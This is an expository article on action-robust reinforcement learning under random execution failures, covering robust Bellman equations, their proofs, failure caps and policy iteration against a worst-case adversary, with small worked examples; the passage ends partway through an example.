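# Action-robust reinforcement learning under random execution failures: Bellman equations, algorithms and sample complexity

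## Learning to act when actions sometimes fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Its standard theory assumes that the agent's chosen action is always carried out. In practice, a robot's actuator may slip when the controller orders a joint to turn, or a patient may forget, refuse or exceed the daily dose that a medication advice system prescribes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, use such examples to motivate action-robust reinforcement learning, the search for decision rules that still earn a good reward when actions go wrong. In their model, an execution failure occurs at each step with a small probability ρ, the failure probability, and replaces the action the agent's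 rule selected with a different one. The agent plans as if the replacement were always the most damaging action available.

### The decision process

The setting is an episodic Markov decision process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At step h the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. It then receives a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean $R_h(s,a)$ and moves to a next state s′ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. After H steps a new episode begins, and Liu and colleagues always start it from the same state $s_1$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state, the action and the step. The subscript h is there because the same action in the same state can have different effects at different steps. A learner therefore has S × A × H separate cases to learn, which comes to 19,200 for a grid of 48 cells with four moves and 100 steps.

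A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state at every step. Its value $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the agent starts in s and follows π. The Q-function $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed as a. Each reward is at most 1, so the value at step h is at most H − h + 1.

When S, A and H are finite, an optimal policy always exists. Its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, state for this episodic setting:

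$$V_h^{*}(s)=\max_{a} Q_h^{*}(s,a),\qquad Q_h^{*}(s,a)=R_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^{*}(s'),\qquad V_{H+1}^{*}(s)=0.$$

Anyone who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can solve the Bellman equation backwards, from the last step to the first. Suppose an action gives an immediate reward of 0.2 and leads to a state with value 3 with probability 0.9 and to a state with value 1 with probability 0.1. Its Q-value is 0.2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.0. If the only alternative has a Q-value of 2.5, the value of the current state is 3.0, the larger of the two. Execution failures change only the maximum in this equation, because the action the agent chooses may not be carried out.

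### Learning the values from experience

An agent that does not know R and P has to learn from episodes. A model-based algorithm counts how often each action led to each next state, turns the counts into estimated probabilities, and solves the Bellman equation for the estimated process. A model-free algorithm skips the model and adjusts its value estimates directly. Q-learning, the classic example, keeps a table of Q-values and changes one entry after each step:

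$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(s,a)+\alpha_t\,\big[\,r+V_{h+1}(s')\,\big],\qquad V_{h+1}(s')=\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a').$$

The term in brackets is the target, which is the reward r just received plus the current estimate of the next state's value. The learning rate $\alpha_t$ sets how far the entry moves towards the target on the t-th visit. For example, if the old entry is 2.0, the reward is 0.5, the next state's estimated value is 2.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.1. These methods are called temporal-difference learning because they correct an estimate made at one moment with an estimate made one step later.

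The choice of learning rate matters. A rate of 1/t on the t-th visit would give every past target equal weight, including early ones based on poor estimates of the next state's value. Jin and colleagues instead use (H + 1)/(H + t), which gives recent targets most of the weight. For H = 10, the rate on the tenth visit is 0.55, compared with 0.1 under equal weighting. They show that this choice prevents errors from growing exponentially when passing back through the H steps.

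Model-free methods need less memory. On the 48-cell grid, a full set of transition estimates has 48 × 19,200 entries, about 920,000, while the Q-table has 19,200. Researchers have long suspected that saving this memory requires more episodes.

Both approaches also need a way to explore. A common method is to take the action that currently looks best and, occasionally, a random one. Jin and colleagues recall an old counterexample to this method that works like a combination lock. At each of the first H/2 steps, only one action keeps the agent on the path to any reward, and a single wrong choice rules out reward for the rest of the episode. A learner whose table starts at zero gets no reward until it happens to take the whole correct sequence, and the chance of that in one episode is at most $A^{-H/2}$. With four actions and 20 steps, that is about one in a million. The remedy is to start the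 estimates high and add a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried, so that it is more likely to choose them. ARRLC, the model-based algorithm of Liu and colleagues, builds on this idea.

### Regret and sample complexity

Regret adds up, over K episodes, how far each episode's policy falls short of the best one:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V_1^{*}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1)\Big].$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent follows $\pi_k$ during episode k, so regret is the expected reward it loses while learning. Liu and colleagues use the same formula but define $V^{\pi}$ as the robust value, which is the expected total reward of π when later failures are the worst possible, and $V^{*}$ as the best robust value that any policy attains.

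Their regret therefore measures how far the policy output for each episode falls short of the best robust policy, not the reward lost during training. The agent trains in a simulator with no failures of its own, and the algorithm injects a harmful action with probability ρ. An episode ruined by these injected failures adds nothing to the regret if its output policy is already the best robust one, while a fragile policy adds to the regret even if the episode goes well. This measure suits a designer who trains in simulation and deploys afterwards. For someone who has to train on the physical robot or on patients, it omits the main concern, which is the losses during training.

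Sample complexity is the number of episodes the algorithm needs before it can output a policy $\pi^{\mathrm{out}}$ that is close to the best with high probability. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V_1^{*}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi^{\mathrm{out}}}(s_1)\le\varepsilon .$$

The designer chooses the tolerance ε and the permitted chance of error δ. A bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity. If regret after K episodes is at most C√K for a constant C, the average shortfall per episode is at most C/√K. By the argument of Jin and colleagues, a policy drawn at random from the K policies then has a shortfall of at most 3C/√K with probability at least 2/3. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many episodes.

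The same two measures allow a fair comparison of model-based and model-free learning. For the ordinary problem, Jin and colleagues proved that, over a long enough run, a version of Q-learning with a refined bonus has regret within a factor of √H of the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee. The suspicion about model-free methods was therefore partly right, but the gap is modest.

### Random timing, worst replacement

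The failure model assumes that chance alone decides when a failure happens. At each step the agent's action goes through with probability 1 − ρ, regardless of the state or the stakes. With ρ = 0.05 and 100 steps, the agent should expect five failures and has less than a one per cent chance of an episode without any. The model does not cover an opponent who could save those five failures for the most dangerous moments, which would do far more harm.

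When an action fails, the model assumes that a hypothetical adversary replaces it with whichever of the agent's available actions leads to the lowest expected reward from that point on. The model therefore covers a dead motor only if "apply no force" is one of the A actions, and it does not cover a joint that breaks off.

Few real failures are malicious, so the worst-case assumption needs a defence. One defence is that a designer may know roughly how often an actuator slips but not which way. A policy with a robust value of 40 earns at least 40 on average under any pattern of replacement at the same ρ, including random ones, so the designer need not know which pattern holds. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer both random and adversarial disturbances in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of test tasks for robust methods, and recommend the adversarial kind when safety has priority. Deliberate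 attack is also possible in some systems. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) had power grids and transport networks in mind in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, because losing a few components of such a system, by accident or sabotage, can destabilise the whole.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that worst-case optimisation in general tends to be too conservative because it ignores what the designer knows about the distribution of disturbances. Suppose a robot can take a short path past a ledge, worth 5 if it gets by and 0 if it falls, or a detour that is always worth 4.6. Passing the ledge takes one step, the chosen move fails with probability ρ = 0.1, and only one of the four possible moves leads over the edge. Against the worst replacement, the short path is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot takes the detour. If failures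 in fact pick one of the four moves at random, the robot would fall with probability only 0.025 and the short path is worth 4.875, so taking the detour loses about 0.28 in expected reward. When the designer knows how failed actions are replaced, whether at random or by some other rule, the method of Klima and colleagues can use that rule instead of assuming the worst replacement.

### Where else uncertainty can enter

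An agent's assumptions can be wrong about its actions, observations, rewards or transitions. Observations are wrong when a sensor misreports the state. In the model of *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), the agent acts on a state that an adversary has shifted by a bounded distance, while the environment moves on from the true state. Rewards and transitions are wrong when the simulator differs from the real system, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) lets both vary within a fixed distance of a nominal model. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, show that replacing actions with probability ρ is a special case of uncertain transitions and rewards, since each failure mixes in the consequences of some other action. Treating the uncertainty as execution failures has a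 practical advantage, because one number, ρ, defines the set of possible models. A designer who works with uncertain transitions must specify that set directly, and Tessler and colleagues point out that it is often unclear where it should come from.

Tessler and colleagues define two models of how an adversary can interfere with an agent's actions. In the probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process (PR-MDP), the adversary's action occasionally replaces the agent's, which they liken to a sudden push. In the noisy action-robust Markov decision process (NR-MDP), the adversary's action blends with the agent's at every step, more like a constant force. Blending makes sense only for continuous actions such as torques, since an agent on a grid that allows only whole moves can't go nine tenths "left" and one tenth "up". More recently, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary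 Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a bounded disturbance to every action, and Kim and Shibuya (2026), in *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization*, look for faster ways to train under the NR-MDP. They favour this model partly because disturbing an action is physically easier than altering how a system responds to it.

### From convergence to guarantees

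The theory of occasional replacement goes back to two independent papers from 2019, though Klima and colleagues acknowledge that one of their methods is comparable to Gaskett's earlier pessimistic form of Q-learning. Tessler and colleagues treated the problem as a game between agent and adversary, and gave a procedure that converges to its solution. Each round solves a complete decision process, so the procedure requires known rewards and transitions. Klima and colleagues changed the target of the temporal-difference update to allow for an adversary taking control, which lets an agent prepare for failures it has never seen in training. They also proved convergence. Both papers use a process that never ends, with later rewards discounted, rather than episodes of fixed length.

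An algorithm can be proven to converge and still need an impractical number of episodes, and neither paper bounded that number. Liu and colleagues gave a bound in a 2023 preprint. In the journal version, *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also state that this kind of robustness adds nothing to the sample complexity of standard reinforcement learning, which here means the number of simulated episodes the learner needs. Caution can still have drawbacks once the policy is in use, as the robot's detour shows.

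## The failure model and its robust Bellman equations

Liu and colleagues define both regret and sample complexity in terms of how far a policy falls short of the best robust value. That value depends on which failures the adversary may cause, so we first need to define the set of behaviours the agent has to allow for. An equation for the value follows from the structure of that set.

### The uncertainty set

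Let π be the agent policy and π′ the adversarial policy, the rule that picks the replacements. The behaviour policy, which describes what the system executes, is then the mixture (1 − ρ)π + ρπ′. Liu and colleagues collect every mixture that the adversary can produce around a given π in an uncertainty set:

$$\Pi^{\rho}(\pi)=\Big\{\tilde\pi:\ \tilde\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)=(1-\rho)\,\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)+\rho\,\pi'_h(\cdot\mid s),\ \ \pi'_h(\cdot\mid s)\in\Delta_{\mathcal A},\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } h\Big\}.$$

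$\Delta_{\mathcal A}$ is the set of all probability distributions over the A actions. The adversary picks one distribution for each state and each step, and no choice restricts any other. Suppose a robot on a grid intends to move right and ρ = 0.1. The set then contains every distribution over the four moves that gives "right" a probability of at least 0.9. The adversary may put the remaining 0.1 on "down", spread it over several moves, or leave it on "right", in which case the robot always executes the intended move.

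Because the adversary may keep the agent's action, ρ is an upper bound on the failure rate. A system that fails with probability 0.05 and then replaces actions by some rule π′ behaves like one in which the adversary takes over with probability 0.1 and follows the agent's policy π half of the time and π′ the other half. The set for ρ = 0.1 therefore includes the set for ρ = 0.05. A policy's robust value can't rise as ρ grows, and a guarantee computed for one failure probability also holds for every smaller one.

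By definition, π′ depends only on the state and the step, but an adversary that also saw the intended action would gain nothing. Averaging its replacements over the agent's intended actions gives another distribution in $\Delta_{\mathcal A}$, so the resulting mixture is already in the set.

Write $C_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s)$ for the expected total reward from step h to step H when the agent starts in s, follows π, and loses control to π′ with probability ρ at each step. The robust value of π is the worst case over adversarial policies:

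$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\min_{\pi'}\,C_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s).$$

The robust Q-function $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same minimum with the executed action at step $h$ fixed as $a$. It therefore accounts only for possible failures after step $h$.

### The two equations

For a given agent policy π, the robust Bellman equation is

$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=(1-\rho)\sum_{a}\pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)+\rho\,\min_{b}Q_h^{\pi}(s,b),$$

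$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=R_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s'),\qquad V_{H+1}^{\pi}(s)=0.$$

With probability 1 − ρ the agent gets the average Q-value of its own choices, and with probability ρ it gets the Q-value of the worst action. For the best robust value, a maximum takes the place of the average. This gives the robust Bellman optimality equation:

$$V_h^{*}(s)=(1-\rho)\max_{a}Q_h^{*}(s,a)+\rho\,\min_{b}Q_h^{*}(s,b),$$

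$$Q_h^{*}(s,a)=R_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^{*}(s'),\qquad V_{H+1}^{*}(s)=0.$$

In a state with two actions whose robust Q-values are 3.0 and 2.5, an agent that never fails would get 3.0. At ρ = 0.1 the state is worth 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.95. At ρ = 0 the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. At ρ = 1 the agent's choices have no effect, so every policy has the same robust value.

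A rearrangement makes the effect of failures easier to see:

$$V_h^{*}(s)=\max_{a}Q_h^{*}(s,a)-\rho\,\Big[\max_{a}Q_h^{*}(s,a)-\min_{b}Q_h^{*}(s,b)\Big].$$

The risk of failure in a state lowers its value by ρ times the gap between the Q-values of its best and worst actions. This loss is close to zero in a corridor where every move is about equally good, but large at a ledge. The agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value, because the loss is the same whichever action it picks. Failures affect its choice only through the values of later states. A robust agent and an ordinary one therefore act alike in the last step of an episode, and their policies can differ only in problems with at least two steps.

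Solving the optimality equation backwards takes hardly more computation than solving the ordinary one. On the 48-cell grid with four moves, each of the 19,200 Q-values is a sum over 48 possible next states. Accounting for the adversary adds one more pass over four numbers in each state. Updates are harder in a general robust Markov decision process, where an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a given set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that each update then requires an optimisation over that set.

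### A short route and a long route

The smallest problem in which failures change the best policy has two steps. At the start, the action "short" leads to a narrow place N and the action "long" leads to a wide place W, both with reward 0. The two actions available at N give rewards of 1 and 0, and the two at W give 0.8 and 0.7. An agent whose actions never fail takes the short route and gets a total reward of 1.

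At the second step the optimality equation gives

$$V(N)=(1-\rho)\cdot 1+\rho\cdot 0=1-\rho,\qquad V(W)=(1-\rho)\cdot 0.8+\rho\cdot 0.7=0.8-0.1\rho .$$

The agent should go to whichever place has the higher value. The values are equal when 1 − ρ = 0.8 − 0.1ρ, which gives ρ = 2/9, or about 0.22. The short route is better when the failure probability is below this threshold, and the long route is better when it is above.

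The first step can also fail, in which case the adversary picks the route. At ρ = 0.3, N has value 0.70 and W has value 0.77, so the adversary sends the agent to N. If the agent chooses "long", it reaches W with probability 0.7 and N with probability 0.3, which gives a robust value of 0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.749. If it chooses "short", it always reaches N, and the robust value is 0.70.

| ρ | V(N) | V(W) | Robust value of "short" | Robust value of "long" |
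|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.790 | 0.889 | 0.790 |
| 2/9 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.770 | 0.700 | 0.749 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

The result depends on the assumption that replacements are the worst possible. If a failed action is instead replaced by one chosen uniformly at random, N is worth 1 − ρ/2 and W is worth 0.8 − 0.05ρ, and the best route changes only at ρ = 4/9. With two actions, half of the random replacements are the action the agent intended, so random failure at rate ρ lowers each route's value as much as worst-case replacement at rate ρ/2, and the threshold doubles.

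For any failure probability between 2/9 and 4/9, the two assumptions lead to different routes. At ρ = 0.3 with random replacements, "short" earns 0.840 on average and "long" earns 0.795. The robust policy therefore loses about 0.045 per episode if replacements are random, which is close to the 0.049 it gains against the worst replacement. In this problem, a designer who suspects that failures are random but isn't sure would lose about as much by wrongly assuming random replacements as by wrongly assuming the worst ones.

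### Proof of the equations

Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for this uncertainty set, the best robust value satisfies the optimality equation, a deterministic policy attains this value, and the order in which agent and adversary commit to their policies makes no difference. The proof works backwards from step H, first for a fixed agent policy π and then for the best one.

At the last step only the immediate reward remains:

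$$C_H^{\pi,\pi'}(s)=(1-\rho)\sum_a \pi_H(a\mid s)R_H(s,a)+\rho\sum_b \pi'_H(b\mid s)R_H(s,b).$$

The adversary controls only the last sum, which is a weighted average of rewards. This average can't be lower than the smallest reward, so the adversary does best by putting all its weight on the action with that reward, denoted $\pi^-_H(s)$. The robust Bellman equation then holds at step H. The adversary can make this choice in every state at once, so a single policy π⁻ is the worst case from every state.

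Now suppose that the equation holds at step h + 1, and that a single adversarial policy π⁻ for the remaining steps attains the minimum in every state. One step earlier,

$$C_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s)=(1-\rho)\sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\Big[R_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)C_{h+1}^{\pi,\pi'}(s')\Big]+\rho\sum_b \pi'_h(b\mid s)\Big[R_h(s,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,b)C_{h+1}^{\pi,\pi'}(s')\Big].$$

The adversary's later choices enter through the expected value of the next state. The proof needs to move the minimum inside that expectation:

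$$\min_{\pi'}\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,C_{h+1}^{\pi,\pi'}(s')=\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{\pi'}C_{h+1}^{\pi,\pi'}(s').$$

Both sides equal the expected robust value of the next state. The left side is at least as large as the right because the adversary on the right may use a different plan for every next state. It is no larger because the single plan π⁻ attains all of those separate minima at once.

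The expressions in square brackets now become $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ and $Q_h^{\pi}(s,b)$. The adversary only has to choose its distribution over replacements at step h, and it again puts all its weight on the action with the lowest Q-value. This gives the robust Bellman equation at step h and extends π⁻ by one step, so we can repeat the argument back to step 1.

Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process in which it earns the negative of the agent's reward. Grand-Clément calls the same situation in general robust problems an "adversarial MDP". Memory brings no advantage in an ordinary decision process, so an adversary that remembered past states and actions could do no more harm than π⁻.

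#### Why a deterministic policy is enough

Let V* and Q* be the numbers that the optimality equation produces when solved backwards. No policy can exceed them. If $V^{\pi}_{h+1}\le V^{*}_{h+1}$ in every state, then $Q^{\pi}_h\le Q^{*}_h$ for every state and action, and the robust Bellman equation gives

$$V_h^{\pi}(s)\le(1-\rho)\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q_h^{*}(s,a)+\rho\min_b Q_h^{*}(s,b)\le(1-\rho)\max_a Q_h^{*}(s,a)+\rho\min_b Q_h^{*}(s,b)=V_h^{*}(s).$$

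A policy π* that takes an action with the highest $Q^*_h(s,a)$ in each state turns both inequalities into equalities. This policy is deterministic and attains V* from every state at every step.

Under occasional replacement, the agent doesn't need to randomize its actions, as it would in many two-player contests. A goalkeeper who always dives left is easy to beat because the result of a penalty depends on both players' choices together. Here, only one of the two chosen actions takes effect, so the expected result is (1 − ρ)Q(s,a) + ρQ(s,b). The agent controls only the first term and the adversary only the second, so the agent's choice of a doesn't change which b does the most harm. Tessler and colleagues used the same separation in their earlier proof for the discounted infinite-horizon case, deriving it by treating the problem as a zero-sum game.

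Other robust problems lack this property even when the adversary chooses separately in each state. Grand-Clément gives an example with a single uncertain state and two actions, where one unknown number p between 0 and 1 sets the transitions of both actions. Raising p makes one action better and the other worse. An agent that always takes the same action can guarantee a value of only 0, because some p reduces that action's value to 0. If the agent takes one of the actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, it guarantees about 0.85. In the model of Liu and colleagues, no single unknown makes one of the agent's actions better and another worse in this way.

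#### Why the order of commitment doesn't matter

The last claim in the theorem, which Liu and colleagues call perfect duality, is that

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}C_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s)=\min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi}C_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s).$$

The left side has the agent commit to a policy before the adversary responds, and the right side reverses that order. Responding is never a disadvantage, so the left side is at most the right side in any problem of this kind.

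To show the reverse, let the adversary commit to the policy π⁻ that replaces the agent's action with one of lowest $Q_h^*(s,b)$. The agent then faces an ordinary decision process with known failures, and its Bellman equation is

$$V_h(s)=(1-\rho)\max_a Q_h(s,a)+\rho\,Q_h(s,\pi^-_h(s)).$$

Substituting Q* into this equation turns the last term into $\rho\min_b Q_h^*(s,b)$, so V* solves it. Because the equation is solved backwards from a fixed final value, it has only one solution, and the agent can therefore get no more than V* against π⁻. The right side of the duality is then at most V*, which is the value of the left side, so the two are equal. Liu and colleagues assert this step in a single line, without the substitution that justifies it.

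An agent that knew the adversary's replacement rule would therefore do no better than one that planned for the worst case. Remembering earlier failures wouldn't help either, because memory is of no use in an ordinary Markov decision process. Knowing in advance when failures will happen would help, but in this model they occur independently at random at each step.

### What happens when the adversary's choices depend on one another

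Moving the minimum inside the expectation in the proof required one adversarial policy that is the worst case in every next state at once. Such a policy exists because the adversary may choose π′ separately for each state and step. Researchers who study robust decision processes call this property rectangularity. In Grand-Clément's test for it, combining any two members of the set, with the choices of one in some states and the choices of the other in the rest, must always give another member. The set of Liu and colleagues meets this condition because any collection of replacement distributions is allowed.

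Suppose a robot has a faulty joint that always slips in the same direction when it fails, but the designer doesn't know whether that direction is left or right. The robot's first step takes it to X or Y with equal probability. At X, moving left earns a reward of 1 and moving right earns 0, while at Y the rewards are reversed. The robot's policy chooses the rewarded move in both places, and the joint fails with probability ρ = 0.2.

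The robust Bellman equation gives a value of 0.8 at both X and Y, so the start is also worth 0.8. But no single fault can lower the start's value that far. A joint that always slips left has no effect at X and lowers the value at Y by 0.2, which leaves an average of 0.9. A joint that always slips right gives the same average. The expectation of the separate minima is therefore 0.8, while the minimum of the expectation is 0.9, so the step in the proof that exchanges the minimum and the expectation fails.

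The robust value is still a valid lower bound, because a free adversary could choose any consistent fault. The designer accepts extra caution in exchange for a simpler calculation. The same applies to time-dependent faults, such as a motor that is either weak or sound for the whole episode.

When the adversary's choices are linked, the exact worst case can be much harder to find. Grand-Clément proves that for a general convex set of transition probabilities, even evaluating one given policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether a network has a circuit that visits each place exactly once. The adversary tries to keep the agent away from a rewarding place, and it achieves the longest possible delay only if such a circuit exists. Without rectangularity, the best policy may also need to remember the past, even when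 only two sets of transition probabilities are possible. There may also be no policy that is best for every distribution over starting states, whereas π* in the action-robust model is best for all of them.

### A cap on the number of failures

A designer may know that failures are too rare for more than a few to occur in one episode. If the cap is one, a plan can have a failure at step 1 or at step 2, but combining those two plans gives two failures, which exceeds the cap. The set of allowed plans therefore fails Grand-Clément's test, and the robust Bellman equation no longer gives the exact worst case.

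The two-route example shows where it fails. Here ρ is still 0.3, but the adversary can take control at most once per episode. If it has not yet done so when the agent reaches the second step, N is worth 0.70 and W is worth 0.77, as before. If it has, N is worth 1 and W is worth 0.8. The first step therefore has no single value of N to use.

The solution is to make the number of failures still available, d, part of the state. The optimality equation then becomes

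$$V_h(s,d)=(1-\rho)\max_a Q_h(s,a,d)+\rho\min_b Q_h(s,b,d-1)\quad\text{for } d\ge 1,\qquad V_h(s,0)=\max_a Q_h(s,a,0),$$

where $Q_h(s,a,d)$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of $V_{h+1}(s',d)$. Within each enlarged state the adversary again has a free choice, so the backward proof works as before. At the start of the example, "long" is now worth 0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.779, compared with 0.749 without the cap. The worst replacement at the first step also changes. Without the cap the adversary sends the agent to N, but with it the adversary sends the agent to W, since N is the better place once no more failures can occur.

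This device comes from work on uncertain transitions and rewards. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, limit the number of steps at which the true parameters of a decision process may differ from the estimated ones. They show that backward induction finds the best policy once the remaining number is part of the state. In their model the adversary also decides when to deviate, so it can wait for the moment at which the agent is most exposed. Applied to replaced actions, their equation is

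$$V_h(s,d)=\min\Big\{\max_a Q_h(s,a,d),\ \min_b Q_h(s,b,d-1)\Big\}\quad\text{for } d\ge 1.$$

If such an adversary can cause only one failure, it waits until an agent on the short route reaches N and then reduces the agent's reward to 0. On the long route, it cannot reduce the reward below 0.7. The failure probability no longer enters the calculation because the adversary, rather than chance, determines when the failure occurs.

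A designer can choose the cap using a probability bound from Mannor and colleagues. If each of 100 steps fails independently with probability 0.05, the bound guarantees that an episode has at most 11 failures with probability at least 95%. The bound is a little loose, since an exact calculation gives at most 9 failures with a probability of about 97%. Mannor and colleagues propose the cap to make robust policies less cautious, and it does so compared with an adversary that may interfere at every step. However, an adversary that can choose when 11 failures occur will often call for more caution than failures at random times.

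The larger state has two drawbacks. It increases the number of states, so a cap of 11 turns 48 grid cells into 576 states. The agent must also observe each failure after it happens to determine its current state. A robot can compare the commanded motion with the measured one, but a medication advice system may never detect that a patient skipped a dose. Mannor and colleagues also study a version in which the deviations are fixed in advance and the agent doesn't observe them. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even when the possible parameters in each state form a single line segment. The problem is tractable when only the rewards are uncertain and the set of possible rewards has a manageable form.

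The PR-MDP avoids this bookkeeping because failures at different steps are independent. The drawback is that it also allows episodes in which every step fails, although it gives them very low probability. At ρ = 0.05, the chance that even four given consecutive steps all fail is about six in a million.

### Comparison with a total-variation ball

Another common way to describe uncertainty is to allow every behaviour policy within a certain distance of the intended one. The total-variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The ball of radius ρ around π contains every behaviour policy that satisfies, in each state and at each step,

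$$\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\tilde\pi_h(a\mid s)-\pi_h(a\mid s)\big|\le\rho .$$

Liu and colleagues note that every mixture (1 − ρ)π + ρπ′ lies inside this ball. The difference between the mixture and π is ρ(π′ − π), and the distance between π′ and π is at most 1. The rest of the comparison is not in their preprint and is derived here from the two definitions.

The ball around a deterministic policy is the same as the mixture set. If π always takes action a, its distance from another distribution is the probability which that distribution gives to actions other than a. A distribution is therefore within distance ρ of π exactly when it takes action a with probability at least 1 − ρ. These distributions are exactly the mixtures (1 − ρ)π + ρπ′, where π′ can distribute the remaining probability ρ over the actions in any way.

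The ball is larger than the uncertainty set when the policy randomises. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and ρ = 0.2. Every mixture in the uncertainty set gives each action a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, but in the ball either probability can fall to 0.3. If the actions give rewards of 1 and 0, as they do at N, the policy's worst-case value is 0.4 under the mixture model and 0.3 under the ball.

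The difference comes from when the adversary can intervene. In the mixture model, failures occur at the same rate whichever action the coin selects, so half of them affect an action whose reward was 0 anyway. An adversary that can use the whole ball can leave the bad action alone and interfere with the good one 40% of the time, which still averages 20%. It can't do this against a deterministic policy, because the agent intends only one action in each state.

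It follows that the best robust values agree. The ball contains the mixture set, so no policy has a higher worst-case value under the ball than under the mixture model, and none can exceed V*. The deterministic policy π* attains V* in the mixture model. The two sets coincide around it in every state and at every step, so it attains V* under the ball as well. In symbols, with $B^{\rho}(\pi)$ for the ball and $V_h^{\tilde\pi}(s)$ here for the ordinary expected reward of following $\tilde\pi$ without further failures,

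$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\tilde\pi\in B^{\rho}(\pi)}V_h^{\tilde\pi}(s)\;=\;\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\tilde\pi\in\Pi^{\rho}(\pi)}V_h^{\tilde\pi}(s)\;=\;V_h^{*}(s).$$

A designer who knows only that the executed policy stays within total-variation distance ρ of the intended policy can therefore solve the same optimality equation and use the same policy π*. The choice between the two models matters for guarantees on a policy that randomises, such as one that still explores after training. For such a policy, the fixed-policy robust Bellman equation can give a higher value than the policy's worst-case return within the total-variation ball.

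## The game against an adversary, policy iteration and continuous control

Tessler and colleagues base a game on the PR-MDP in which the agent and the adversary improve their policies in turn until neither can do better. The researchers then adapt this procedure to neural networks that control simulated robots.

### The PR-MDP as a zero-sum game

The decision process never ends, and a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. Because the remaining problem is the same at every step, policies and values depend only on the state, not on the time step. The number of states is finite, but actions may form a continuous range, such as all torques between −1 and 1, as long as rewards and transitions vary continuously with the action.

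In a zero-sum Markov game, two players each choose an action in every state, and whatever one player gains the other loses. If the agent picks a and the adversary picks b, the PR-MDP corresponds to a game with

$$r_\rho(s,a,b)=(1-\rho)\,r(s,a)+\rho\,r(s,b),\qquad P_\rho(s'\mid s,a,b)=(1-\rho)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\rho\,P(s'\mid s,b).$$

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In the PR-MDP a deterministic pair always exists, as in the episodic model, and its value satisfies the discounted form of the robust Bellman optimality equation:

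$$v^*(s)=(1-\rho)\max_a q^*(s,a)+\rho\min_b q^*(s,b),\qquad q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^*(s').$$

We can't solve this equation backwards because there is no last step, but discounting lets us solve it iteratively. If two guesses at v* differ by at most 1 in every state, substituting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γ. Repeated substitution therefore converges to a single solution from any starting guess. Tessler and colleagues mention this method, called value iteration, but concentrate on policy iteration because the main learning methods for continuous control resemble it.

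### Policy iteration with two players

Probabilistic robust policy iteration starts from any adversarial policy and repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversarial policy fixed and find the agent's best response. The agent now faces an ordinary decision process with known failures. Call the resulting value $v_k$.
2. In every state, let the adversary switch to the action b with the lowest $r(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b)\,v_k(s')$.

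The procedure stops when the adversarial policy no longer changes. In step 2, the adversary only compares its own actions, whereas a general Markov game would require solving a small game in every state, because the best replacement would depend on the agent's reply.

The two-route problem illustrates the procedure if the agent returns to the start after collecting its reward at N or W and chooses a route again. This example uses ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9 and begins with a harmless adversary that takes the short route and picks the better action in both places.

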